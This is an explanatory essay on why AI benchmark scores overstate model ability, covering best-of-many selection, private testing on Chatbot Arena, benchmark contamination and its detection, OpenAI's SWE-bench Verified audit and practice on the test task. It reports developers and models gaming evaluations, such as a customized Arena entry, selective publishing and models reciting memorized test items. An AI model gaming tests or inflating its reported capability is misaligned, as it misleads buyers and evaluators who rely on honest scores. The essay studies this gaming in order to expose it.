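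Some evidence suggests that developers haven't distorted scores very much. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares estimates of model capability from nine benchmarks whose results leading developers have published with estimates from ten whose results they haven't. If developers were training heavily for the benchmarks they advertise, or publishing only flattering results, their models should look better on the first nine. The difference was not statistically significant, but 19 benchmarks are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and practice for an advertised test could also help on similar tests that developers don't advertise.

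### How a model differs from a job applicant

An employer may need years to find out how good a worker is, but a software company can test a new model on last month's work in an afternoon. Lange argues that a signal is worth less when employers learn a worker's ability sooner. A model's developer should therefore gain less than a worker would from spending heavily on a score that doesn't reflect ability, at least where buyers can check the model's work themselves.

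Buyers and users often can't judge a model's ability by trying it. A company can easily see whether a model formats invoices correctly, but a patient who asks about a drug interaction may never find out that the answer was wrong. Rare failures are also hard to catch in a short trial. If a model makes a serious mistake once in 1,000 tasks, a buyer who tries it on 100 has about a 90 percent chance of seeing none. Nobody has time to try every new model either, so scores still influence which ones get a trial.

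Usage data are consistent with customers using scores as a first filter. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) matches ratings from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, with traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. Models within 150 points of the Arena leader handled 70 percent of the traffic. But customers did not all choose the leader, and they spread their use over more developers from January 2025 to August 2026. Price differences and customers' own trials could explain some of this.

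Copies of a model are identical, so a good trial of a model is more useful than a reference for a worker. If one hospital tests a model carefully and publishes the results, every other hospital can learn about the same model. However, an inflated score can mislead thousands of buyers about the same product, whereas an employer misled by a diploma makes one bad hire.

All this assumes that buyers get the version that was tested. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did well on Chatbot Arena, but the tested version was not the one Meta had released to the public. The leaderboard's operators said Meta had customized it to appeal to human voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). They added the public version to the leaderboard and changed their rules.

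The most important difference may be that a model's ability isn't fixed before the test. Schooling doesn't change the ability of Spence's workers, but a developer can train a model directly on the skill that a benchmark tests. The same spending may produce both general ability and skill that is useful only on that test. Real preparation therefore probably mixes the cases in the illustration, in proportions that vary by benchmark.

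Somebody also has to design the test, which Spence took as given. In *Signaling Design* (Camboni, Niu and colleagues, 2025), profit-seeking schools decide how much their grades reveal. When all workers are worth hiring, a school with no competitors gives everyone the same grade and collects the gains as fees. Competing schools try to attract able students by letting them stand out, which makes grades more informative but also leads students to waste more effort on getting them. This result doesn't carry over directly to benchmarks, because their makers seldom depend on developers' fees. But developers do choose which scores to advertise, and some have closer ties to a test. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports that OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, under an agreement to keep the partnership secret until the release of its o3 model. OpenAI promised only verbally not to train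 on the benchmark.

### The best of twenty

Unlike a job applicant, who takes an exam as one person, a developer can build 20 versions of a model, test them all and release the one with the highest score. That score will usually overstate the model's ability, even if nobody has cheated or practiced for the test.

Suppose the 20 versions are equally good, and each one's score is its true level plus some luck. If the luck is independent across versions and follows a bell curve, the highest score will on average be 1.87 standard deviations above the true level, compared with 0.56 for two versions and 2.25 for 50. For models that score around 80 on GSM8K, where luck has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, the best of 20 would look about 2.4 points better than it is. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, similarly warns that if you choose the model with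 the fewest errors on a test set, its true error rate is higher than its test error rate, sometimes by a lot.

Usually the versions do differ in ability, so part of the winner's lead is real. Suppose that ability accounts for 60 percent of the variance in scores, and that everything else, such as luck and practice for the test, accounts for 40 percent. Models with high scores tend to be high on both. If the two parts are independent and follow bell curves, the best estimate of a gap in ability is

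gap in ability = gap in scores × (variance from ability / total variance).

A lead of 10 points therefore implies a lead of about 10 × 0.6 = 6 points in ability.

More testing can remove only some of the other 4 points. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, write a score as the sum of true quality, a systematic bias and random noise. The bias includes the effects of leaked questions and of training aimed at the test. Suppose that 1 of the 4 points comes from luck and 3 from skill specific to the test. On a second round of similar questions, the 10-point lead would shrink to about 9, because only the luck would change. The developer might conclude that almost all of the lead was real, and would find out that 3 more points were specific to the test only when the model did a different kind of work.

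This matters more when a developer makes several selections in a row, as the Olmo 3 team did when it used benchmarks to choose pretraining data, midtraining data and finished checkpoints. If there are three stages, each with 20 candidates whose scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the best candidate at each stage scores about 3.7 points above average. With the same percentages as before, 2.2 of those points come from ability, 1.1 from test-specific skill and 0.4 from luck. The luck disappears when the developer trains the model further and retests it, but the test-specific skill may stay. If it does, the final score is about 10.5 points higher after three stages, while ability has risen by 6.7.

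Some gains in skill are stage-specific, meaning that they help at only one stage of training or selection. For example, a set of documents might help tiny models predict benchmark answers but do nothing for the full-sized model that the developer later trains on the same documents.

Selection also leaves candidates that are more alike. Suppose ability accounts for 60 percent of the variance in scores, and an early round removes the weak candidates and halves the variance in ability. If everything else varies as much as before, ability then accounts for 30/70, or 43 percent, of the remaining variance, and a 10-point lead among the survivors implies, on average, a 4.3-point lead in ability. Models across a whole market can also become more alike. Raman and colleagues found that the gap between the first and tenth models on Chatbot Arena shrank by 53 percent from July 2024 to September 2026,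 and the gap between the first and fiftieth by 66 percent. As models get closer, a small amount of luck can move one up or down several places.

Benchmark scores may separate good models from mediocre ones without showing which is best. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) compared 33 models' results on Thai legal questions with a general index of AI intelligence. The index sorted the models into broad tiers but did not put the leading ones in the right order.

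### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. The site turns these votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that one model beats another depends only on the gap between their ratings. A model with a 100-point lead over another beats it about 64 percent of the time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. It found that some developers had privately tested many versions of a model and published only the result they liked best. From January to March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard and another 16 on the leaderboard for images. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard. The paper found no private tests by academic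 laboratories.

To see how much developers could gain from private testing, the researchers entered two identical copies of a small model made by Cohere, where several of them work. The copies were rated 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The researchers also entered two different versions of a larger Cohere model, which were rated 1059 and 1097, with nine models ranked between them. In one passage, they report that privately testing 10 versions gained about 100 points in simulations, but in another they report a gain of about 50 points for 20 versions.

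LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the simulated gains depend on how much the researchers let the versions vary. By its own calculation, testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes each adds only about 11 points, and the advantage fades as new votes come in after release. It also noted that its rules on private testing had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test privately. The margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the results gave no reason to think that one was better.

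That last point is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism. Nobody thinks the copies differed, and a developer who could publish only the better result would still score 17 points higher than with the worse one. The margins of error, roughly 21 points either way, imply a standard deviation of about 11, so the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high on average. This is well below the simulated figures. It is about twice LMArena's figure, mostly because it assumes fewer votes.

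A gain of that size can matter near the top of the ranking. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) reported that the first-ranked model beat the twentieth only 58 percent of the time, a gap of about 56 points. They proved that entering copies of a model can benefit its developer even if every vote is honest and voters share the same tastes. Each copy gives the developer another chance of coming first. It also changes the competition for every other model, but that effect is small, so extra copies help any developer with a real but uncertain chance of coming first. The advantage would disappear with unlimited votes.

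New votes can correct for luck but not for developers tuning a model to Arena users' tastes. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mix from zero to 70 percent, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with little improvement on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so the experiment doesn't show that the model would have climbed as far on Arena itself. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its results had agreed closely with Arena's, but that agreement might not hold for a model trained for one of them.

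Access to Arena data is also unequal. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models (models anyone can download) had together received less than a third. If the data helps, companies with many models on the leaderboard can get it most easily, whether or not those models are the best. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since Cohere competes on the leaderboard that LMArena runs.

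Gains in Arena ratings seem to come mostly from developers getting better at what Arena users want, rather than from luck. Raman and colleagues found that when a developer was 10 points further behind the leader in a category such as math or coding, its next model tended to gain 4.8 points more there. Low ratings that were partly bad luck would produce some of this pattern. To estimate how much, the researchers split 116,257 votes at random into two halves, rated the models separately on each, and found that luck would account for about 1 of the 4.8 points. This analysis doesn't show how useful the gains are outside Arena.

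### What happened on Kaggle

Kaggle, a company that runs machine learning contests, provides the best evidence that repeated testing can be fairly harmless. Entrants check their models against a public leaderboard during the contest, and a separate secret test decides the winner. In 2019, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared results on the two tests in about a hundred contests. If entrants had been fitting their models to quirks of the public test, their scores should have fallen on the secret one. According to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), the study found little evidence of any substantial drop. Rankings also held up well, a result that *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes as deeply surprising.

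One likely reason is that the tests were large, since machine learning test sets typically have at least 10,000 examples. At that size, the score of a model that is right 80 percent of the time has a standard deviation of only 0.4 points, so the best of 20 equally good models would score about 0.75 points too high. This is probably an overestimate, because similar models tend to get the same examples right, and a lucky set of examples raises all their scores together. On Chatbot Arena, by contrast, each version gets its own few thousand votes.

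Kaggle awards prizes based on a secret test, so entrants have less reason to chase the public score. A developer who publishes a benchmark score usually faces no such test afterward.

In the Kaggle study, the secret test contained new examples of the same kind as those in the public one. Models did about as well on both, which is good evidence that repeated testing doesn't mostly reward luck. The study can't show whether they would have done well on a different task, because any skill specific to that kind of test would have raised both scores.

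Other work suggests that tuning inflates some scores more than others. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) looks at automated searches for the best training settings, which can pick settings that do better on the data used for tuning but worse on new data. This did not happen in about 60 percent of the searches. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes tuning directly on the test as common practice and suggests that researchers tolerate it because they assume everyone does it. If everyone gained equally, the ranking would not change, but a laboratory that can run 1,000 trials will gain more than one that can run 10.

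### When a harder test picks worse models

When too many models pass a test, making it harder can backfire if the test covers only some of the skills that buyers need. *Tougher Educational Exam Leading to Worse Selection* shows this with an economic model of job candidates. A higher standard can exclude people who are only fairly good at what the exam tests but very good at other parts of the job, so the average quality of those who pass may fall.

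Suppose a law firm cares equally about a model's reasoning and its writing, but the benchmark tests only reasoning. The scores here are invented:

| Model | Reasoning (tested) | Writing (not tested) | Value to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 65 |
| B | 70 | 90 | 80 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 50 |

With a pass mark of 40, all three models pass, and their average value to the firm is 65. Raising the mark to 60 removes C and lifts the average to 72.5. Raising it to 80 removes B, the most valuable model, and lowers the average to 65. This wouldn't happen if reasoning and writing always improved together, so the risk that a higher mark excludes a better model depends on how closely the tested and untested skills are related.

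Benchmark scores can give developers an incentive to improve different skills from the ones buyers need. Dave and colleagues simulated a market in which developers, buyers and investors all respond to published scores. They modeled their benchmarks on the tests of 2023, which gave more weight to reasoning and coding than the simulated buyers did, and less to communication and safety. A developer that followed the scores therefore invested in the wrong mix of skills for those buyers. The simulation shows how a market can keep rewarding the wrong improvements without anyone trying to deceive buyers. It doesn't show how large the problem is in reality, because the researchers built the mismatch into it.

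A test may also reward skill at taking tests. In *Job Market Cheap Talk*, Weksler and Zik study an employer who knows this and asks candidates beforehand how well they expect to do. The employer judges a poor result more leniently if the candidate admitted to being bad at tests, but gives less credit for a high score if the candidate predicted it. Some candidates will therefore answer honestly if the test depends enough on test-taking skill. A developer that admits its model had little practice for a benchmark is asking for the same leniency, and buyers have some reason to grant it if the admission also has a downside for the developer.

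## How much of a score is memory of the test items?

When Alder and Birch could both train on leaked answers, buyers learned nothing from a pass. Real leaks vary more in their effect. A model may have seen half of a benchmark's questions in training and since forgotten most of them, or it may remember them all but be able to solve them without that memory. Finding test questions in the training data is therefore only the first step in estimating how many points the leak added.

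### How the questions get in

Developers take much of their pretraining text from the web, where researchers post many benchmarks in full. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which introduces a search engine for exact phrases in web-scale text, traces contaminated questions to several sources. Some tests, including SWE-bench and the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, use material that was already on the web. Other benchmarks and online quizzes reuse questions from GSM8K, and blogs and papers quote questions from GPQA as examples. Most of the contaminated entries included both the question and the answer.

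Deleting exact copies solves only part of the problem. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that paraphrased questions get past filters that look for matching text, and that datasets derived from a benchmark can too. For example, a filter may miss a question about Beth's cookies that has been rewritten to be about Ben's muffins, even if the numbers are the same.

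SWE-bench solutions are harder to keep out of training data. The tasks are bugs that the projects' developers have already fixed, so later versions of the software contain the solutions, and release notes and online discussions often describe them. A company can't easily exclude all this material, because coding models should learn from popular Python projects.

Some benchmark tasks contain their own solutions. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a manual review that found that, for about a third of successful SWE-bench patches, the solution appeared in the issue report or the comments below it. A model can copy such a solution without having memorized it, so a search for memorized answers won't explain why it passed the task.

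### What each detection method misses

Anyone who has the training data can search it for test items. *HRM-Text* (2026), a report on two small language models, describes a common procedure. The researchers cut each question into overlapping runs of tokens, looked for those runs in the training data, and checked whether the model did better on questions with more matches. The larger model showed a significant effect on DROP, a reading test, with runs of 13 tokens but not with runs of 20. Short runs can match stock phrases unrelated to the test, while long runs miss lightly edited copies. Most developers also keep their training data private, so outsiders can't run this check.

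Outsiders can instead measure the probability a model assigns to the test's wording, since models tend to assign a higher probability to text they have trained on. This method has some support, because models that assign a higher probability to GSM8K's wording also tend to lose more points between GSM8K and GSM1k, a newly written imitation of it. But a model may also assign a high probability to a question because its wording is ordinary.

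*Hubble* (2025) tests the method on models whose training data contained known numbers of copies of test questions. Each trial paired a question from the training data with one that wasn't in it, both from the broad multiple-choice exam MMLU. The best technique correctly identified the training question 58 percent of the time when the data contained one copy, 73 percent with four copies and 94 percent with 16. Random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The method also requires the model's probabilities, which most commercial services don't reveal.

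A third approach is to give a model the first half of a question and see whether it can produce the rest. A success is hard to interpret because the model may be able to guess much of the rest from the first half. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) avoids this problem by letting models continue writing after they have answered a question. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a pretrained model from the Chinese company Baidu, went on to write the next questions in the test, in order and with the answers, although none of them were in its input. It even reproduced a typo, "examble". Counting only complete matches of question and answer, the researchers got it to recite 96 percent of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 80 percent of GSM8K's test questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base recited 9 percent of HumanEval and 1 percent of GSM8K's test questions.

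The typo is hard to explain unless the model had seen the test. But a model that recites nothing may also have seen it, because a model can remember an answer without being able to reproduce the question word for word.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that OpenAI published in August 2024. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three engineers on each, and removed those that seemed broken or unclear. The scoring is the same as in SWE-bench, and models don't see the tests their patches must pass.

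By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) attributes many of the remaining failures to flaws in the benchmark rather than to the models.

The auditors took the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent, or about 82 tasks. In about 49 of these, the tests rejected correct solutions that differed from the original in some detail. One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, but its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a working solution that uses any other name fails.

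In another 26 or so tasks, the tests checked for requirements missing from the description. For example, the developers of a mathematics library fixed three bugs at once, and the task describes only one of them but tests for all three. The remaining seven or so tasks had other faults.

The reviewers looked only at tasks that were hard for o3, so the 59.4 percent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks are about 16 percent of the 500, and some of the tasks nobody reviewed may also be flawed.

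Flaws like these reward memory. One task comes from Django, a popular toolkit for building websites, and its tests require a new option called `edit_only`, a name the description never gives. A skilled programmer who has never seen the fix could build the right feature, call it something else and get no credit. A model that remembers Django's release notes can supply the name, but without that memory even a strong model would need a very lucky guess. `edit_only` appeared in GPT-5.2's written reasoning while it worked on this task, along with the correct suggestion that the option might have arrived in version 4.1.

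GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. If memory explains all 31, it added at least 6.2 points to the model's score. But the model may have guessed some of the solutions, and OpenAI shows the model's reasoning for only one task.

OpenAI then looked for memorized tasks more systematically. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 had the task description, the human fix and the tests, and 15 turns to get details from each model. Another model graded how much each model revealed, and OpenAI also checked whether GPT-5 had disclosed too much in its questions. Staff then reviewed the strongest examples and published one for each model.

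The three examples aren't equally convincing. Gemini got only the ID of a Django task and produced the description and the fix, a small change to the pattern that decides which usernames are valid. GPT-5.2 got a hint that Django shouldn't query its database when a username is missing. Its answer also checked for a missing password, as the real fix does, though the hint didn't mention that check.

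Claude quoted a comment and several lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy library. The fix was to delete those lines, which were already in the codebase that every model gets with the task. The example therefore shows that Claude remembered part of Astropy. OpenAI presents it as recall of the fix, but it is weaker evidence of that.

OpenAI concludes that higher scores on the benchmark increasingly reflect how much of it a model saw in training. That conclusion combines three claims, and the audit supports them to different degrees:

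| Claim | Evidence in the audit | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The model saw the item in training | All three models reproduced details of the fixes or descriptions of some tasks | One published per model, no total |
| The model can recall it | The same transcripts, after questioning designed to bring the details out | One published per model, no total |
| Recall raised the score | GPT-5.2's reasoning about `edit_only`, and its success on tasks that looked almost impossible | One shown, 31 suspected |

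OpenAI also says that models are more likely to solve problems they have seen, but doesn't estimate by how much. It stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026 after finding many broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro too (Ganhotra, 2026, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*).

### Counting the tasks and hiding the names

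In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed models the task descriptions from SWE-bench Verified a piece at a time, without the code, and had experts judge whether the replies contained details that the models hadn't yet been given. For each model, the experts found signs of recall on more than 65 percent of tasks, and on more than 18 percent the model produced part of the actual fix or its tests.

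The lower figure is safer because the higher one includes cases in which a model only named the right file, which a good programmer can often guess from a bug report. *Cross-Context Verification* cites an earlier study in which models named the right file up to 76 percent of the time on SWE-bench, but also up to 53 percent elsewhere.

To see whether familiarity affected scores, Chen and colleagues disguised the codebases. They renamed files and functions, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`, reordered and rewrote some of the code without changing what it did, and reworded the complaints. The scores of four models fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. They tested the model with the largest drop only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of recall. Renaming alone lowered the other three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points.

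The disguise may have lowered scores by making the tasks harder. Chen and colleagues checked this with 110 tasks that were newer than one of the models, GPT-5.4-mini, and it scored 17.27 percent both with and without the disguise. This suggests that the disguise did not make the tasks harder, but the model solved only 19 tasks each time. If the disguise had reduced its successes by the same proportion as on the older tasks, it would have solved four or five fewer, and chance could hide a difference that small.

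The lost points also measure familiarity with the codebase, which is broader than memory of the test. A model that has learned Django's codebase will find a bug there faster, even one that nobody has fixed yet. That knowledge is valuable to a company that uses Django, but much less so to one whose code is private.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* gives more direct evidence that memory of a test can influence a model's work. It looks at Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that models carry out by typing commands. On 9 of 63 tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules while working that appeared only in the hidden tests, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. An earlier audit that the paper cites had changed a task's instructions to contradict one of these rules, but the model kept following the old rule.

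### Planting the answers on purpose

Deliberately adding test questions to a model's training data is the cleanest way to measure how much leaked questions raise its score. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained models on web text mixed with questions and answers from seven benchmarks, leaving out 10,000 questions for comparison. Their largest model, with 1.6 billion parameters, correctly answered 52 percent of the questions left out, 68 percent of those it had seen four times, 82 percent of those it had seen 12 times and 95 percent of those it had seen 144 times.

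These models had little time to forget the test questions because they trained on only about 20 tokens per parameter, an older rule of thumb that most developers now far exceed. When the researchers stopped adding test questions and continued training a small model on fresh text, for five times the rule-of-thumb amount, even 144 copies of a question no longer affected its score. In another experiment, they added four copies of each question partway through the training of OLMo-7B, a larger model. Its scores rose by 17 points on average, but 87 percent of that gain disappeared over the next 13 percent of the remaining training. Forgetting seems to require new text, because a model that trained on the same text repeatedly kept part of its advantage. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) also found substantial forgetting, though 144 copies may still have had a small effect.

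The timing of a leak also matters. *Hubble* reports that models forgot questions they saw only in the first quarter of pretraining but remembered those from the last quarter especially well. This is a problem for developers who save their maths and code for late in training, because those collections are likely to contain many test questions.

The advantage a model gets from seeing test questions can also fade and then return. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) added five copies each of the GSM8K test and a programming test called MBPP near the start of a further 25 billion tokens of pretraining. The contaminated models' advantage over clean ones jumped and then shrank to almost nothing. The researchers then gave both groups the same post-training, which used only legitimate practice problems, and the contaminated models scored higher again,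 mostly by 2 to 4 points. A developer who checks for contamination only before post-training could miss it.

Whether such gains carry over to other questions seems to depend on the training method. When Kocyigit and Yildirim fine-tuned the models on worked examples, the advantage appeared only on the leaked tests. When they used reinforcement learning, a smaller advantage also appeared on similar tests that hadn't leaked. So a model can learn something useful from leaked questions.

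In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) put between 1 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test into the training data of small models. Up to 10 copies had little effect on scores, but with about 100 the models could recite the solutions almost perfectly. Scores fell back to roughly zero when the researchers reworded a problem or changed its numbers. These models had at most 344 million parameters and couldn't solve the problems without memorizing them, so their high scores came from memory alone. A model that already knows some mathematics might benefit more from training on the same test items.

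A leak during post-training can raise a score more, because little training follows it. In an experiment in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model on 15,000 clean examples and another on a slightly smaller set that included three copies of six whole benchmarks. The contaminated copy scored 10.8 points higher on average. A third copy, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, beat the contaminated copy by about 8 points. The leak therefore raised the average score by more than half as much as the extra training did.

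Accidental leaks in a real project have more mixed effects. Ettinger and colleagues ran part of Olmo 3's midtraining twice, with and without the contaminated material. Removing it lowered scores substantially on some benchmarks, including DROP, but made almost no difference on a set of programming problems that the model couldn't solve either way. Memory of the test items doesn't explain all of the decline on DROP, because removing the contaminated material also removed more than 60,000 legitimate practice examples.

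### How many points in released models?

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* recalculates the scores of four pretrained models on 20 benchmarks, counting as wrong every question that a model could recite. Two of the models lost about 1.5 points or less, and another lost 5.0. ERNIE lost 16.6 and dropped from first place to last. Its GSM8K score fell from 91 to 17.

This way of scoring is deliberately harsh. A model that has memorized the problem about Beth's cookies can probably also multiply 4 by 24. If ERNIE could earn back 70 percent of its lost points without memory, it would still come first, even if the other three kept their original scores. The 16.6 points are therefore an upper limit on what the recited questions added, but the total effect of memory could be larger because the method misses questions that a model remembers but doesn't recite.

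A change of rank like ERNIE's seems unusual. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compares 47 public models' results on original and reworded questions, after testing the method on 74 models deliberately trained on benchmark data. It finds that contamination mostly raises all the models' scores together, so it distorts the scores more than the ranks.

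### Could strong models solve the items anyway?

A model can have seen an answer and still work it out for itself. *SWE Atlas* (2026), which introduces a newer set of coding tasks, compares models' successful solutions with the human ones and finds them too different to have been recited word for word. A model could still remember one decisive detail, such as the name `edit_only`, and write the rest itself.

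Anthropic has made a similar case for its own models. *Section 6*, an online summary of part of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model's SWE-bench results stayed about the same however strictly Anthropic filtered out tasks the model might have memorized. On CharXiv, a test of reading scientific charts, the model scored 83.2 percent on the original questions and 85.1 percent on altered ones. If it had been relying on memory, it should have scored lower on the altered questions. *Benchmark Contamination*, from the same online summary, reports that Anthropic left out a third benchmark, MMMU-Pro, because many of its images were in the training data and equivalent new questions were hard to make.

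Outsiders can't always check such claims. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic wrote in a footnote that its lead over the previous version held after excluding problems that showed signs of memorization. *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores* objects that the company still advertised the full score of 64.3 percent and didn't name the excluded problems. The footnote supports the claim that the new model is better than the old one, but a buyer can't work out how well either model does without the suspect problems.

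The models most capable of solving a problem from scratch may also be the most likely to remember the answer. In Bordt and colleagues' experiments, including four copies of a question in the training data added about 5 points for a model with 124 million parameters and 20 points for one with 1.6 billion, though both trained on the same amount of text. *E2E-SWE* (2026) finds a similar pattern among leading models building whole programs from a specification. Three of the strongest, Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, each had between 24 and 30 tasks on which more than half of their code matched the original program in runs of 12 tokens. Eight other models had none. A detailed specification could explain some of the overlap, but the other models worked from the same specifications.

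## How much of a score is practice at the type of task?

A model that has never seen a benchmark's questions may still have trained on thousands like them. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) calls this "training on the test task", which means using knowledge of the type of task tested, but not the test items, when training a model. A developer who trains a model on GSM8K's test questions is careless or cheating, but no rule forbids training it on half a million other math word problems.

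Developers give models this practice in several ways. The Qwen and OLMo 1.7 teams mixed example instructions and answers into pretraining. StableLM 2's developers rewrote some pretraining text to look more like question answering. Google and Meta chose the pretraining data for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by testing how different mixes affected benchmark scores, which can amount to practice even if nobody adds practice questions. The Olmo 3 team's 80 trials of math data worked in much the same way.

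A ban on training models for the type of task in a benchmark would be hard to write, because people want models that answer questions and developers naturally train them on questions and answers. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues accept the practice as legitimate, or at least unavoidable, and compare it to altitude training. At the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is at 2,340 meters, runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organizers didn't ban such training, and athletes came to see it as a good way to prepare. The problem for benchmarks is that some models have had more training on the type of task than others.

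### Fifty-six models, before and after practice

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. Base models have been pretrained but haven't had the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. The researchers split them into those from before and after November 2023, because technical reports began to mention this kind of practice around then.

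Newer models might score higher just because their developers used more computation to train them. To allow for this, the researchers estimated the number of arithmetic operations in each model's pretraining (its pretraining compute) as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Llama 2 70B trained on 2 trillion tokens, which comes to about 8.4 × 10²³ operations. Llama 3 8B is much smaller but trained on 15 trillion tokens, so it took nearly as many, about 7.2 × 10²³.

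They then fitted this equation to the scores on MMLU and GSM8K:

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N + r + ε

A is a model's accuracy and C is its compute. The score from random guessing is r, which is 25 percent on MMLU because each question has four options. Models with log C below the threshold c do no better than guessing, and above it accuracy rises by α for each unit of log C. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, and ε is random variation. The main quantity of interest is θ, the average lead of a newer model over an older one with the same compute.

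That lead was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models on three passes through the same practice material, which was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 math problems for GSM8K. Afterward, the difference between newer and older models was about half a point on each test, too small to distinguish from zero. The older models gained much more from the practice, as you would expect if the newer ones had already done most of it.

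Moving the date of the split to September 2023 or January 2024 gave similar results, as did splitting the models by language. Models trained on both English and Chinese scored 9 points higher on MMLU and 12 higher on GSM8K than models trained mainly on English, and that lead also disappeared when the models had equal practice. The two splits group many of the same models together, so the language split is only partly a separate test.

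### Making the gap appear on purpose

A gap that disappears with practice may not have been caused by practice, so the researchers tried to create one by giving some models practice. They trained a copy of each of the larger older models once through the practice material. The copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' lead. When the originals and the copies all got further practice, the difference shrank to about 0.6 points.

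The practiced copies of older models were also hard to tell from newer models. A simple classifier given only a model's compute and GSM8K score could tell older models from newer ones with 74 percent accuracy. When the older models had practiced, its accuracy was 53 percent, barely better than chance.

This practice took little training. One pass through the math material is about 200 million tokens, or 0.01 percent of what Llama 2 trained on. The models that had practiced least needed the least extra training to gain points, whereas Spence's cost condition requires better models to have that advantage.

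The other check changed the form of the questions. ARC Challenge, a set of grade-school questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, usually use "cloze" scoring. A program calculates the probability the model assigns to each possible answer as a continuation of the question, without showing the model a list of options, and counts the most probable answer as the model's choice. Newer models had no clear lead on either test when scored this way.

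The researchers then rewrote the same questions in MMLU's format, listing the options and asking the model to pick one. Newer models now led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. After all the models had practiced on multiple-choice questions, the lead was no longer statistically significant.

Memorization of the test items doesn't explain this well, since a model that had memorized ARC's answers should have done well in both forms. MMLU showed the same pattern in reverse. Newer models' lead nearly disappeared under cloze scoring, so they didn't seem to know much more than older models with the same compute, but they were better at multiple choice. Ettinger and colleagues found a similar problem while building Olmo 3. Models ranked in much the same order on tests where they write their own answers as they did under probability-based scoring, but in a different order on multiple-choice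 tests.

### Where part of the gap remained

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated the comparison on five harder benchmarks, without adapting the practice material to them.

| Benchmark | Newer models' lead before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (a harder MMLU with ten options) | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| GPQA (hard science questions) | 1.4 | About 0 |
| MuSR (reasoning) | 1.5 | About 0 |
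| BBH (reasoning) | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MATH, hardest level | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The remaining leads on MMLU Pro and MATH were statistically significant, but the one on BBH wasn't. Some of these leads may reflect the wrong kind of practice. The multiple-choice practice questions mostly had four options, so the models had little practice at choosing options beyond D. When the researchers cut MMLU Pro to four options per question, the lead after practice fell to 1.6 points and was no longer significant. The study can't rule out that the rest is real progress.

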